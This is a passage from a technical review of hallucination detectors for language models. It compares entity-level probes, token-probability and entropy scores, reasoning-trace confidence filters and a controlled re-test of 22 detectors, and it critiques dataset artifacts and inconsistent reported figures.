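The detectors described so far give each answer a single score, which suits a trivia question because the answer is either right or wrong. But a page of text may be correct except for one invented name, and a single score can obscure that error and doesn't show which name to check. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens, giving 497 of them a probability of 0.9 and the three tokens of the invented name only 0.1. The geometric mean is 0.888, barely below the 0.9 of a page without the name. The minimum token probability does fall to 0.1, but on a page that long some harmless adjective will often be just as improbable.

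*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) separately scores each entity, such as a name, date, place, quantity or citation. Other fact-checking methods wait for a finished sentence, break it into claims and look each one up, which is slow and doesn't show which tokens contain the error. An entity is a specific run of tokens, so a detector can score it while the model is still writing.

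### Labelling entities with web search

To collect long answers full of checkable details, Obeso and colleagues started with the existing LongFact set of 2,280 prompts and added about ten times as many on specialised topics, famous people, published research and landmark court cases. They asked each model to include as many specific details as it could.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported, or unverifiable. An entity had to be right in its context, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery would count as wrong. The researchers treated both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinations. Some obscure but true details therefore count as errors, and a probe trained on these labels may partly learn to flag obscurity.

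A person independently checked 50 of the entities and agreed with 84% of the labels. In a larger test, the researchers had a language model insert 904 errors into 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. It correctly labelled every altered detail it picked out, and missed the other 175 because it never picked them out.

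### Training a probe to score every token

The linear probe is the usual logistic regression, applied to every token instead of one. It takes the hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the network and gives each token i a score pᵢ. A second version adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's weights, in the layers below the probe, so training changes the hidden states as well as the probe.

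The labels apply to whole entities, but the error may lie in one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in entity s).

BCE is the loss that ordinary probes minimise. The label yₛ is 1 if entity s is wrong, and yᵢ is 1 if token i belongs to a wrong entity. Tokens inside an entity get a weight wᵢ of 10 and all others get 1, because most tokens lie outside entities.

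Suppose the four tokens of a wrong entity score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first part of the loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, because every low score adds to it. The second part is only 0.11, because it depends only on the highest score. If the entity were correct, the second part would be 2.30, and training would push the 0.9 down. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from all the tokens at first and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

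Evaluation follows the same rule, with each entity taking the highest score among its tokens. The entity in the example scores 0.9.

### How well the probes found wrong entities

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The token-confidence baselines scored each entity by the lowest probability or the highest entropy among its tokens. To measure semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers, the researchers cut the text off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations from the model. The table gives the AUROCs.

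| Test set and model | Token probability | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical questions), 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
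| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematics), 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, even the linear probe beat the best baseline by at least 0.09. The probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, while the baselines used no labels, but the probes needed far fewer than that. On three other models, with only 2,000 labelled answers per model, linear probes scored 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact and probes with adapters scored 0.87 to 0.89.

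Results on short answers are more mixed. For the 8B model, the entropy of the token probabilities beat the linear probe on TriviaQA. The scores in those two rows are also high partly because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, which removed the borderline cases.

An AUROC of 0.905 still leaves many false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities, the 70B probe with adapters catches 72% of the wrong ones on LongFact. If 10 of the 100 entities in an answer were wrong, it would flag about seven of those and nine correct ones.

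Obeso and colleagues also tried having the 70B model stop and decline to answer whenever a token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. But the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, so its correct answers fell from about 21% of all questions to about 10%.

Unlike a linear probe, the adapters also change what the model writes, because they change its hidden states. With the settings behind the table, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the adapted 8B model's answers to the original's only 34.4% of the time, and the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's token probabilities fixed this. The judge then preferred the adapted model 52.8% of the time, MMLU was 71.2%, and the AUROC on LongFact was still 0.890.

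### Transfer to other models and to reasoning

Any of these probes can also check text that another model wrote, by running the text through the probe's own model. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five models, using probes with adapters. Each probe's AUROC on other models' text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better, whichever model wrote the text.

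The probe must therefore be using something other than information found only in the writing model's activations when it produced the name. It may use information about the subject stored in the reading model, or features of the text, such as the kinds of detail that models tend to fabricate. Entity type alone cannot explain the results, because the probes for Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well within each type, such as dates, people and organisations.

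Linear probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC below long-answer probes on long answers, no matter how many training examples they had. This is inconvenient because short answers are far easier to label.

The MATH results are more surprising, because the probes weren't trained on mathematics and the solutions contain few entities. Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probe was close to chance when they applied it to school mathematics, while the linear probes here reached 0.845 and 0.864. Training on long answers about many subjects may have helped.

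The scoring rule for MATH makes this result harder to interpret. Each solution's score was the highest score among its tokens, so longer solutions had more chances of a high score. If harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes, some of the AUROC may reflect length. The rule also puts token probability at a disadvantage, because a single unusual word can set the score for a whole solution. Semantic entropy, which compared only the final answers, avoids both problems, and it slightly beat the linear probe on the 8B model.

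The probes also do not reliably catch false relations between real entities, such as a claim that a real senator blocked a treaty the senator never opposed. No single name is wrong in such cases, although the labelling process sometimes marked the whole phrase.

### A probe with more layers

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that can also detect combinations of the numbers in the hidden state. They trained it on Qwen2.5-7B using LongFact answers with labels of the same kind. Their loss gives extra weight to tokens the probe gets wrong and penalises high scores spread over many tokens.

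| Test set | Linear probe | Multilayer probe |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| LongFact, extended prompts | 0.889 | 0.940 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 |

The multilayer probe had the higher AUROC on three of the four sets. The loss function may matter as much as the extra layers, since removing its term for difficult tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.372.

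These figures are not comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues, because Liang and Wang scored each token separately instead of each entity. Their token-probability baseline was below chance on every set, at 0.462 on LongFact and 0.300 on TriviaQA, whereas token probability did far better than chance in the earlier study. Each probe's reported accuracy is also identical to its AUROC to four decimal places, so at least one set of figures is probably mislabelled.

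### Why token probability flags too much

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), later published as *HalluEntity*, tested token confidence on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The researchers started from an existing list of the individual facts in each biography, each marked true or false. GPT-4o matched these facts to the words in the text, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. An average biography has 120 labelled units, of which 18 (15%) are wrong. The researchers call all of these units entities, even words such as "he" and "on".

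The table compares five scores, with Llama 3 8B computing the probabilities. Precision is the share of flagged units that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong units that the score flags. Both are measured at the threshold that best balances them.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
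| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

In an average biography, token probability would catch about 13 of the 18 wrong units but also flag about 61 correct ones.

One reason is that a fact can have many valid wordings. After "She has appeared in several", a model might give "films" a probability of 0.3, "movies" 0.3 and "plays" 0.1. "Films" then looks doubtful, even though "movies" means the same thing. Claim-conditioned probability corrects for this by using a second model to judge which alternatives agree with the chosen word and which contradict it. It then divides the probability of the agreeing words, including the chosen one, by the total probability of both groups, which here gives 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. The correction did not raise the AUROC on these biographies, so synonyms cannot be the only problem.

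Names and numbers also cause false alarms, because they are hard to predict even when they are right. Many towns could follow "born in", and a rare surname has a low probability in almost any sentence. Low probability is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular name is invented. Errors are also more common in names and numbers. About 31% of proper nouns and 36% of numbers in the biographies were wrong, compared with 12% of prepositions.

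SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence, but it missed many wrong names. In one biography it gave "Santa Cruz" too little weight, because removing either word alone hardly changes the sentence. Focus scores only keywords, which helps its AUROC because function words are rarely wrong. It still raised many false alarms among names, flagging "American" and "A Bronx Tale" in a biography where both were correct.

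ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but Yeh and colleagues computed the probabilities with 17 other models. The scores therefore measure how unlikely ChatGPT's text is under another model, which may differ from ChatGPT's own uncertainty. When Obeso and colleagues used each model's own probabilities, the AUROC on LongFact was 0.71 to 0.76. They also left out function words and took the lowest probability in an entity instead of an average, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from using the model that wrote the text.

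### How an early mistake makes later ones look likely

Errors in the biographies became more common towards the end of a sentence. Of the first six words, 9% were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. Token probability had the opposite pattern, so it raised more false alarms at the start and missed more errors at the end.

A model computes each token's probability taking the text so far as given, so the tokens that follow an error can still be highly probable. In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States. The model began with "Spanish", to which it gave a low probability, and then repeated the wording of the question, which was highly predictable after that first word. An uncertainty score based on token probabilities was only 0.06 for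 this wrong answer.

They explain the problem with a simplified model in which each token is true or false and depends only on the one before:

P(true now) = P(true now | true before) × P(true before) + P(true now | false before) × P(false before).

Suppose the earlier token has a 0.4 chance of being true. The next token has a 0.95 chance of being true if the earlier one is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false, so its overall chance is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.44. The language model provides only something like the 0.95.

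Focus tries to correct this by passing uncertainty forward along the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones:

score of a keyword = its own uncertainty + 0.9 × attention-weighted average of earlier scores.

Suppose a club's name has an uncertainty of 0.5 and puts 60% of its attention on a token that scored 4 and 40% on one that scored 1. The weighted average of those scores is 2.8, and adding 90% of it to the name's own 0.5 gives a score of 3.02. Carrying scores forward this way helped Focus miss fewer errors towards the end of sentences, but it also flagged more correct words there, because a word can draw on an earlier mistake and still be right.

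Vazhentsev and colleagues instead learn the correction from data. Their method, TAD, is a linear regression that estimates how trustworthy each token is from the token probabilities, the attention weights to up to ten earlier tokens, and its own estimates for those earlier tokens. These estimates do not exist at first, so training runs twice, and the second round uses the output of the first. TAD gave the "Spanish" answer an uncertainty of 0.75.

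TAD was tested on eleven tasks with the same kind of measure as Goloburda and colleagues used, which discards the most suspect answers first (0 is a random order, 1 the best possible). For Llama 3.1 8B, TAD averaged 0.545, the total probability of the answer 0.336 and Focus 0.305. Focus, the hand-written correction that did best on single words, was therefore no better than total probability on whole answers. TAD did less well on unfamiliar data. On question sets missing from its training it averaged 0.434, barely above the 0.419 of total probability, and when trained on questions and tested on summaries and translations it did worse than total probability. These tests scored whole answers, so they do not measure how well TAD's token scores locate an error.

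### Log-probabilities as a time series

An average also discards the order of high- and low-confidence tokens. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps that order by treating an answer's log-probabilities as a time series. For each token, its detector receives 20 log-probabilities, covering the chosen token and the leading alternatives, and five summaries of them, such as the chosen token's rank and the entropy among the alternatives. It doesn't need access to hidden states.

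The detector is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. HALT runs it forwards and backwards over the answer, then averages its output over the 15% of tokens where its internal signal is strongest. The detector has only about 5 million parameters, but it gives just one score per answer, and the backward pass requires the finished text. A forward-only version could run while the answer is being written, but it performed worse.

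Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 labelled answers from four kinds of task and tested it on ten kinds, including mathematics and code. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wrong and right answers.

| Detector, with Llama 3.1 8B log-probabilities where it uses them | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| HALT | 0.670 |
| Lettuce, a text classifier about 30 times larger | 0.640 |
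| Text classifier trained on the same answers as HALT | 0.619 |
| Logistic regression on whole-answer statistics | 0.430 |
| Perplexity | 0.340 |

The gap between HALT and the logistic regression suggests that the order of the values matters. Perplexity scored very low partly because the test applied one threshold to tasks with very different error rates. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.707 for HALT and 0.630 for perplexity. Lettuce, which was trained on that set, reached 0.826.

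In most of these tests, Llama 3.1 8B computed the probabilities of text that other models had written. When Llama wrote the answers itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD (reading comprehension), 0.65 on CoQA (questions in a conversation) and 0.59 on XSum (news summaries). SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with 20 further samples, scored 0.65, 0.91 and 0.68 on the same datasets, respectively.

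A trained HALT detector also transfers poorly to another model. The Llama version's score fell from 0.670 to 0.540 on log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, where random guessing scores 0.507. This is a harder test than the transfer between models in Obeso and colleagues' study, where each probe still used activations from the same model and only the model that generated the text changed.

### Confidence over stretches of reasoning

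Models that reason before answering can write tens of thousands of tokens on one problem. A common way to improve their accuracy is to generate many such reasoning traces and take a majority vote on the final answers. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) discard traces with low token confidence before the vote.

They measure the confidence at each token from the k most probable candidates:

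Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j).

The score is high when one candidate has most of the probability, because the others then have very low probabilities. For example, three candidates with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

Averaging confidence over the whole trace can hide a breakdown in the middle. If a trace of 20,480 tokens has a confidence of 3 throughout, except for one stretch of 2,048 tokens at 1, its average is still 2.8. Fu and colleagues therefore average over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and score the trace by its lowest window average, or by the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages. Their tail confidence score averages only the last 2,048 tokens, where the model reaches its conclusion.

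The main experiment used 512 traces per problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence and weighted each remaining trace's vote by its confidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics competitions, with tail confidence as the measure of confidence.

| Model and competition | Single trace | Majority of 512 | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
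| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The filter helped DeepSeek-8B greatly but Qwen3-32B hardly at all. It hurt GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, which the researchers attribute to wrong traces with high confidence. HMMT has only 30 problems, so the four-point drop is just over one problem. Keeping all 512 votes and weighting them by average confidence changed almost nothing.

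The lowest window confidence can be tracked while the model is writing, so it can also save computation. The researchers complete 16 traces for each problem, set a threshold from the most confident of them, and stop any later trace as soon as a window falls below it. They stop sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, these two rules together cut the tokens that GPT-OSS-120B generated by 84.7%, while accuracy went from 97.1% to 97.9%. Some of the saving comes from ending the vote early, which does not require a confidence score for each window.

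Fu and colleagues noticed that low-confidence stretches often contain words such as "wait" and "however". In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of such words at the start of each new paragraph in a trace. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, "Wait" had an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right one. "Therefore" was less probable in traces with wrong answers (1.6%) than in those with right answers (4.1%). Such words may mark hard problems as much as mistakes, since a model also uses "wait" when it corrects itself.

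High confidence at a single step can mislead too. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) describes a trace that reached the wrong answer, 998, at its third step with a confidence of 0.91, before the reasoning had settled. Its method, TRACE, ends the reasoning only when the same answer has recurred over several recent steps with steady confidence. This avoids stopping at a passing mistake, but it would still accept a wrong answer that the model kept repeating.

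## A controlled re-test of 22 detectors

The studies so far each tested a few detectors on their own choice of models, questions and labels, so their results are hard to compare. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors under common conditions, using six datasets and twelve open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B, but only four on the other eleven models. It concludes that many of the high scores in earlier work came from how the datasets were built. Good evidence supports this conclusion, but the conclusion also applies to some of the paper's own results.

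### Datasets that supply the answers

A detector is meant to judge answers that the model wrote, but many test sets supply the answers, usually one right and one wrong for each question. The researcher runs the question and a supplied answer through the model and reads the activations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu place four of their six datasets in this group: HaluEval (general questions), MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA (817 questions that people often answer with a popular misconception) and a set of questions about legal cases. They describe the prompt as containing both the right and the wrong answer.

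Ready-made right and wrong answers can differ in ways unrelated to truth. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, the right answers come from an older dataset and are mostly short, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. One question asks which city contains 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue. The right answer, "New York City", has 13 characters, while the wrong answer is a 67-character sentence that puts both in Albany. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, found that labelling every answer longer than 27 characters as wrong is 93.3% accurate on this part of HaluEval.

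Length is sometimes a valid clue to errors. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers also tend to be longer when a model writes its own answers and another model judges them. In HaluEval, however, much of the difference in length arises because the right and wrong answers have different writers.

To measure such clues, Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored text similarity without using the model. They represented each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight, and took the cosine similarity between the wrong answer and the reference. This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They suspect that a detector relies on the same clues if its AUROC is less than 0.05 above the control's.

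The printed formula must be incomplete. It compares the two answers to a question with each other, so both get the same value and the AUROC would be 0.5. But the independent audit *judging by the cover* supports the finding. Its classifier used only the text of the answers and reached 0.973 on HaluEval, 0.821 on MedHallu and 0.715 on TruthfulQA. Removing the most revealing pairs from TruthfulQA left 476 of 790 and brought the classifier close to chance.

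Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested their own probe, DRIFT, with and without supplied answers. DRIFT averages the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the network. It subtracts the averages from one another and feeds the six differences to a logistic regression, along with two measures of how far apart each pair of layers is. DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions.

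That drop of 0.34 reflects several changes. The new answers needed new labels, and a model's own mistakes may be subtler than the ones ChatGPT made on request. Still, the probe's score of 0.96 on supplied answers was a poor guide to its performance in use.

### Results for Llama 3.3 70B

The table gives the AUROC of the text-similarity control and nine of the detectors. P(True) prompts the model to classify an answer as true or false and uses the probability of its reply. Activation variance is a classifier trained on how much the activations differ across ten sampled replies. PRISM uses the hidden state after a prompt about truthfulness.

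| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, no model | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not available |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Classifier on token probabilities | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
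| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

HaluBench covers several subjects, and RAGTruth contains answers based on supplied documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat these two as the trustworthy datasets because the model wrote its answers freely. On HaluBench, probes trained on labelled answers reached 0.91, while mean log-probability reached 0.56 and SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with ten further samples, reached 0.54. On RAGTruth, most methods were close to 0.5.

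The gap between 0.91 and 0.56 exaggerates the advantage of activations, because the probes were trained on labels and the mean log-probability was not. A fairer comparison is with the classifier trained on five summaries of the token probabilities, such as their mean, minimum and slope. It reached 0.76 on HaluBench and 0.62 on TruthfulQA, closing about half of the gap to the best probe on each.

Subtracting layers, as DRIFT does, brought no clear benefit. Averaged over the twelve models, simply joining the hidden states from several layers gave AUROCs of 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.883 on HaluBench, compared with 0.669 and 0.879 for DRIFT. SAPLMA, the 2023 method, averaged 0.706 and 0.879 using a single layer and a single token.

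According to the text, several methods that need no right-or-wrong labels performed near chance on HaluBench, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62. But the results table gives 0.67 for three of them, including the semantic entropy probe. That is well below 0.91 but well above chance. P(True), which needs no training, reached 0.68 on TruthfulQA.

### Who wrote the answers

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected the answers in *RAGTruth* from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, none of which are among the twelve tested models. They paid people to mark the unsupported passages. Those labels apply only to those answers, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu could not have used them for new answers written by Llama 3.3.

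HaluBench has the same problem. According to *Lynx* (2024), which introduced it, 4,000 of its roughly 15,000 examples come from four question sets. Half of these examples keep the original correct answer, and in the other half GPT-4o changed the answer slightly so that it contradicts the source. Another 10,000 examples come from HaluEval, which the re-test was meant to avoid, and 900 come from RAGTruth. HaluBench therefore consists mostly of supplied answers.

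The probes in the re-test therefore used activations from a model processing an answer it had not generated. Such activations can still be informative, since probes in Obeso and colleagues' study did almost as well on other models' text as on their own model's text. But these activations reflect the text and the processing model's own knowledge, and they may lack whatever was unusual about the generating model's activations when it made the mistake.

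This mismatch affects other detectors more. As with the ChatGPT biographies, the mean log-probability measures how probable another author's wording is under Llama 3.3. Semantic entropy measures how much Llama's own answers vary, but the label is for an answer Llama did not write. If a dataset contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question, both get the same semantic entropy, so the AUROC is 0.5 however well the method works in normal use. Low scores are therefore weak evidence against such methods.

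Some of those scores may have a simpler cause, the sampling temperature. According to the study's reproducibility notes, all text generation ran at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. Ten samples would then be identical, and any method based on their differences would fail. Activation variance could hardly have reached 0.82 on identical samples, so the stated temperature is probably wrong for at least some of the experiments.

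The wording of HaluBench's answers can also hint at whether they are correct. Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings* mapped the answers by meaning, without using the questions or source passages, and found that right and wrong answers formed separate clusters only in the HaluEval part. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu drew their 500 examples at random, about two thirds of them came from that part.

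The paper's own control also suggests this. In one figure, the text-similarity score is about 0.50 on datasets where the model supposedly wrote freely, but the results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. The probes also learned HaluBench unusually fast, reaching their full AUROC with only 20 labelled examples. Model size hardly mattered on HaluBench. SAPLMA scored 0.895 with Gemma 3 4B and 0.911 with Llama 3.3 70B, as one would expect if a small model can pick up the clues as easily as a large one. On TruthfulQA, where knowledge should help more, its AUROC ranged from 0.634 with Gemma 3 4B to 0.874 with Qwen2.5-72B.

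The probes beat the control on HaluBench by about 0.14, so the kind of wording the control measures may not fully explain their score. But 0.91 is not a clean estimate of how well they would detect a model's own errors.

### Figures that disagree

Hussain and Kantarcioglu present RAGTruth as an unsolved test for detectors that read activations, and state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. But their results table has two exceptions, activation variance at 0.78 and PRISM at 0.39.

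The low value may be due to chance. The study held out a fifth of each dataset for testing. For RAGTruth, that is 100 answers, with about 31 in the smaller class. A detector that guessed at random would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95 out of 100 such tests. A score of 0.78 is far outside that range. If it is correct, RAGTruth is not unsolved and activation variance was by far the best method on it, but if it is a mistake, other entries in the table may also be wrong. The researchers ran additional checks only on AUROCs above 0.85, so they did not run them on this result.

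Activation variance produced a strange result on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.27, which means it usually ranked right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest that the model repeats popular myths consistently, so its errors on this dataset come with low variance. But the detector is a trained classifier, so it should have learned that relation from the labels.

Another possible cause is how the pairs were split. If the ten samples depend only on the question, a right and a wrong answer to it have identical variances. If the wrong answer is in the training set and the right one is in the test set, a classifier that has memorised the question will call the right answer wrong. Enough pairs split between the two sets would push the AUROC below 0.5.

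DRIFT's own scores vary between parts of the paper.

| Dataset | Main results | Extra checks on high scores | Transfer test, same training and test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.910 | 0.640 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.890 | 0.401 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.915 | 0.804 |

Different settings might explain these gaps, but the MedHallu gaps are large enough to change the conclusion. DRIFT also fails the study's test on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC of 0.729 is about 0.04 above the text-similarity control, less than the required 0.05, yet the paper counts it as evidence of an internal signal. SAPLMA narrowly passes the same test with an AUROC of 0.751.

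### Running times

Once the activations were available, SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds to check an answer from TruthfulQA with Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT took 1.2 seconds and 4.2 GB of memory, because it works with 49,164 numbers per answer. The classifier on token probabilities took 2.1 milliseconds. SelfCheckGPT has to generate ten more replies, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate takes about ten minutes of GPU time per question.

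These times are more useful for ranking the methods than for planning a system. The study adds 9.6 milliseconds per answer to obtain the activations, which is very little for a model with 70 billion parameters. That figure appears to be the 15.6 seconds it took to load saved activations from disk, divided by the 1,634 answers in TruthfulQA. If so, it excludes the time to run the language model. SAPLMA's 111 milliseconds is probably mostly overhead, since its calculation is one weighted sum of 8,192 numbers and should take far less time.

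The ten-minute figure for SelfCheckGPT looks too high. At that rate, TruthfulQA alone would need 272 hours of GPU time. The researchers report 18 to 24 hours on eight GPUs for the full evaluation of a 70-billion-parameter model, or at most 192 hours of GPU time. SelfCheckGPT still needs much more computation than a probe.

### Near-perfect probes on supplied answers

Two other studies from 2026 report even higher scores for simple probes, and both used supplied answers. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B on up to 400 answers per dataset. Linear probes on the last token of the answer reached 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval's question-answering part, 0.921 to 0.960 on claims checked against Wikipedia, and 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA. (These are the scores at the best layer, measured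 on about 80 answers, which slightly favours the probes.)

On HaluEval, the probes did only a little better than a text-only classifier, which reached 0.973, so their scores are little evidence that the models' activations encode truth on this dataset. The spread of attention from the last answer token in the first block, where the network has hardly begun to process the text, is a much cruder signal, but it still had an AUROC between 0.866 and 0.941.

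Aiersilan attributes the attention result to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the source passage supports the answer. But wrong answers are also longer, and a sentence like the one about Albany ends in a full stop, while "New York City" ends in a name. Either difference could change the attention from the last token, and would be a simpler explanation. On the datasets without a source passage, the same kind of score did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.489 and 0.774 even at the best of three blocks.

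Repeated-sampling methods scored between 0.425 and 0.541 in all of Aiersilan's tests. Aiersilan attributes this to the same mismatch between samples and labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found similar scores but took them as evidence that the methods fail.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, investigated why simple probes do so well on supplied answers. They took the difference between the average hidden states of wrong and right answers, as Roy and colleagues had done for steering, and called it the mean shift, or δ. They scored each answer by how far its hidden state lies along δ. Across three models and three datasets, this score had an average AUROC of 0.834. A logistic regression on the full hidden state, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952. The mean-shift score's improvement over chance (0.5) was about 74% of the logistic regression's.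 None of the twelve more complicated designs they tried beat the logistic regression.

When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.499, which they take as evidence that the signal depends on this one direction. But the AUROC would fall to about 0.5 on almost any dataset, whatever the other directions contain. Removing δ gives right and wrong answers the same average state, so a logistic regression fits its training data best by giving every number in the state a weight of zero, which leaves it at chance.

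The other directions can help a great deal even though they are useless alone. Suppose each answer's hidden state has two numbers, and three answers are right and three are wrong.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | −2, 0, 2 | −1, 1, 3 | 0.67 |
| Second number | −2, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.50 |
| First minus second | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

The averages for right and wrong answers differ only in the first number, so δ uses only that one. The second number contains the same noise, so subtracting it from the first cancels the noise and separates the answers perfectly. Lee and colleagues found that a method that estimates such correlations reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

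They also checked whether δ merely reflects length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval's dialogue part and 0.511 on FaithDial, another set of dialogues, so it cannot explain the 0.952. Other features of style could still contribute, and so could repeated questions. Their version of TruthfulQA has 4,135 answers, about five per question, and some are nearly the same. For example, one wrong answer about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is that it is about smoking weed, and another is that it is about smoking marijuana. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe can classify the test answer correctly just because it resembles the training answer.

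In further support, Lee and colleagues report that removing δ while the model runs makes the model more truthful, and strengthening δ makes it less truthful. They measured this with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which again use supplied answers. TurnTrout estimated that simple rules could answer 79.6% of these without seeing the question, so the choices contain many clues other than whether they are true.

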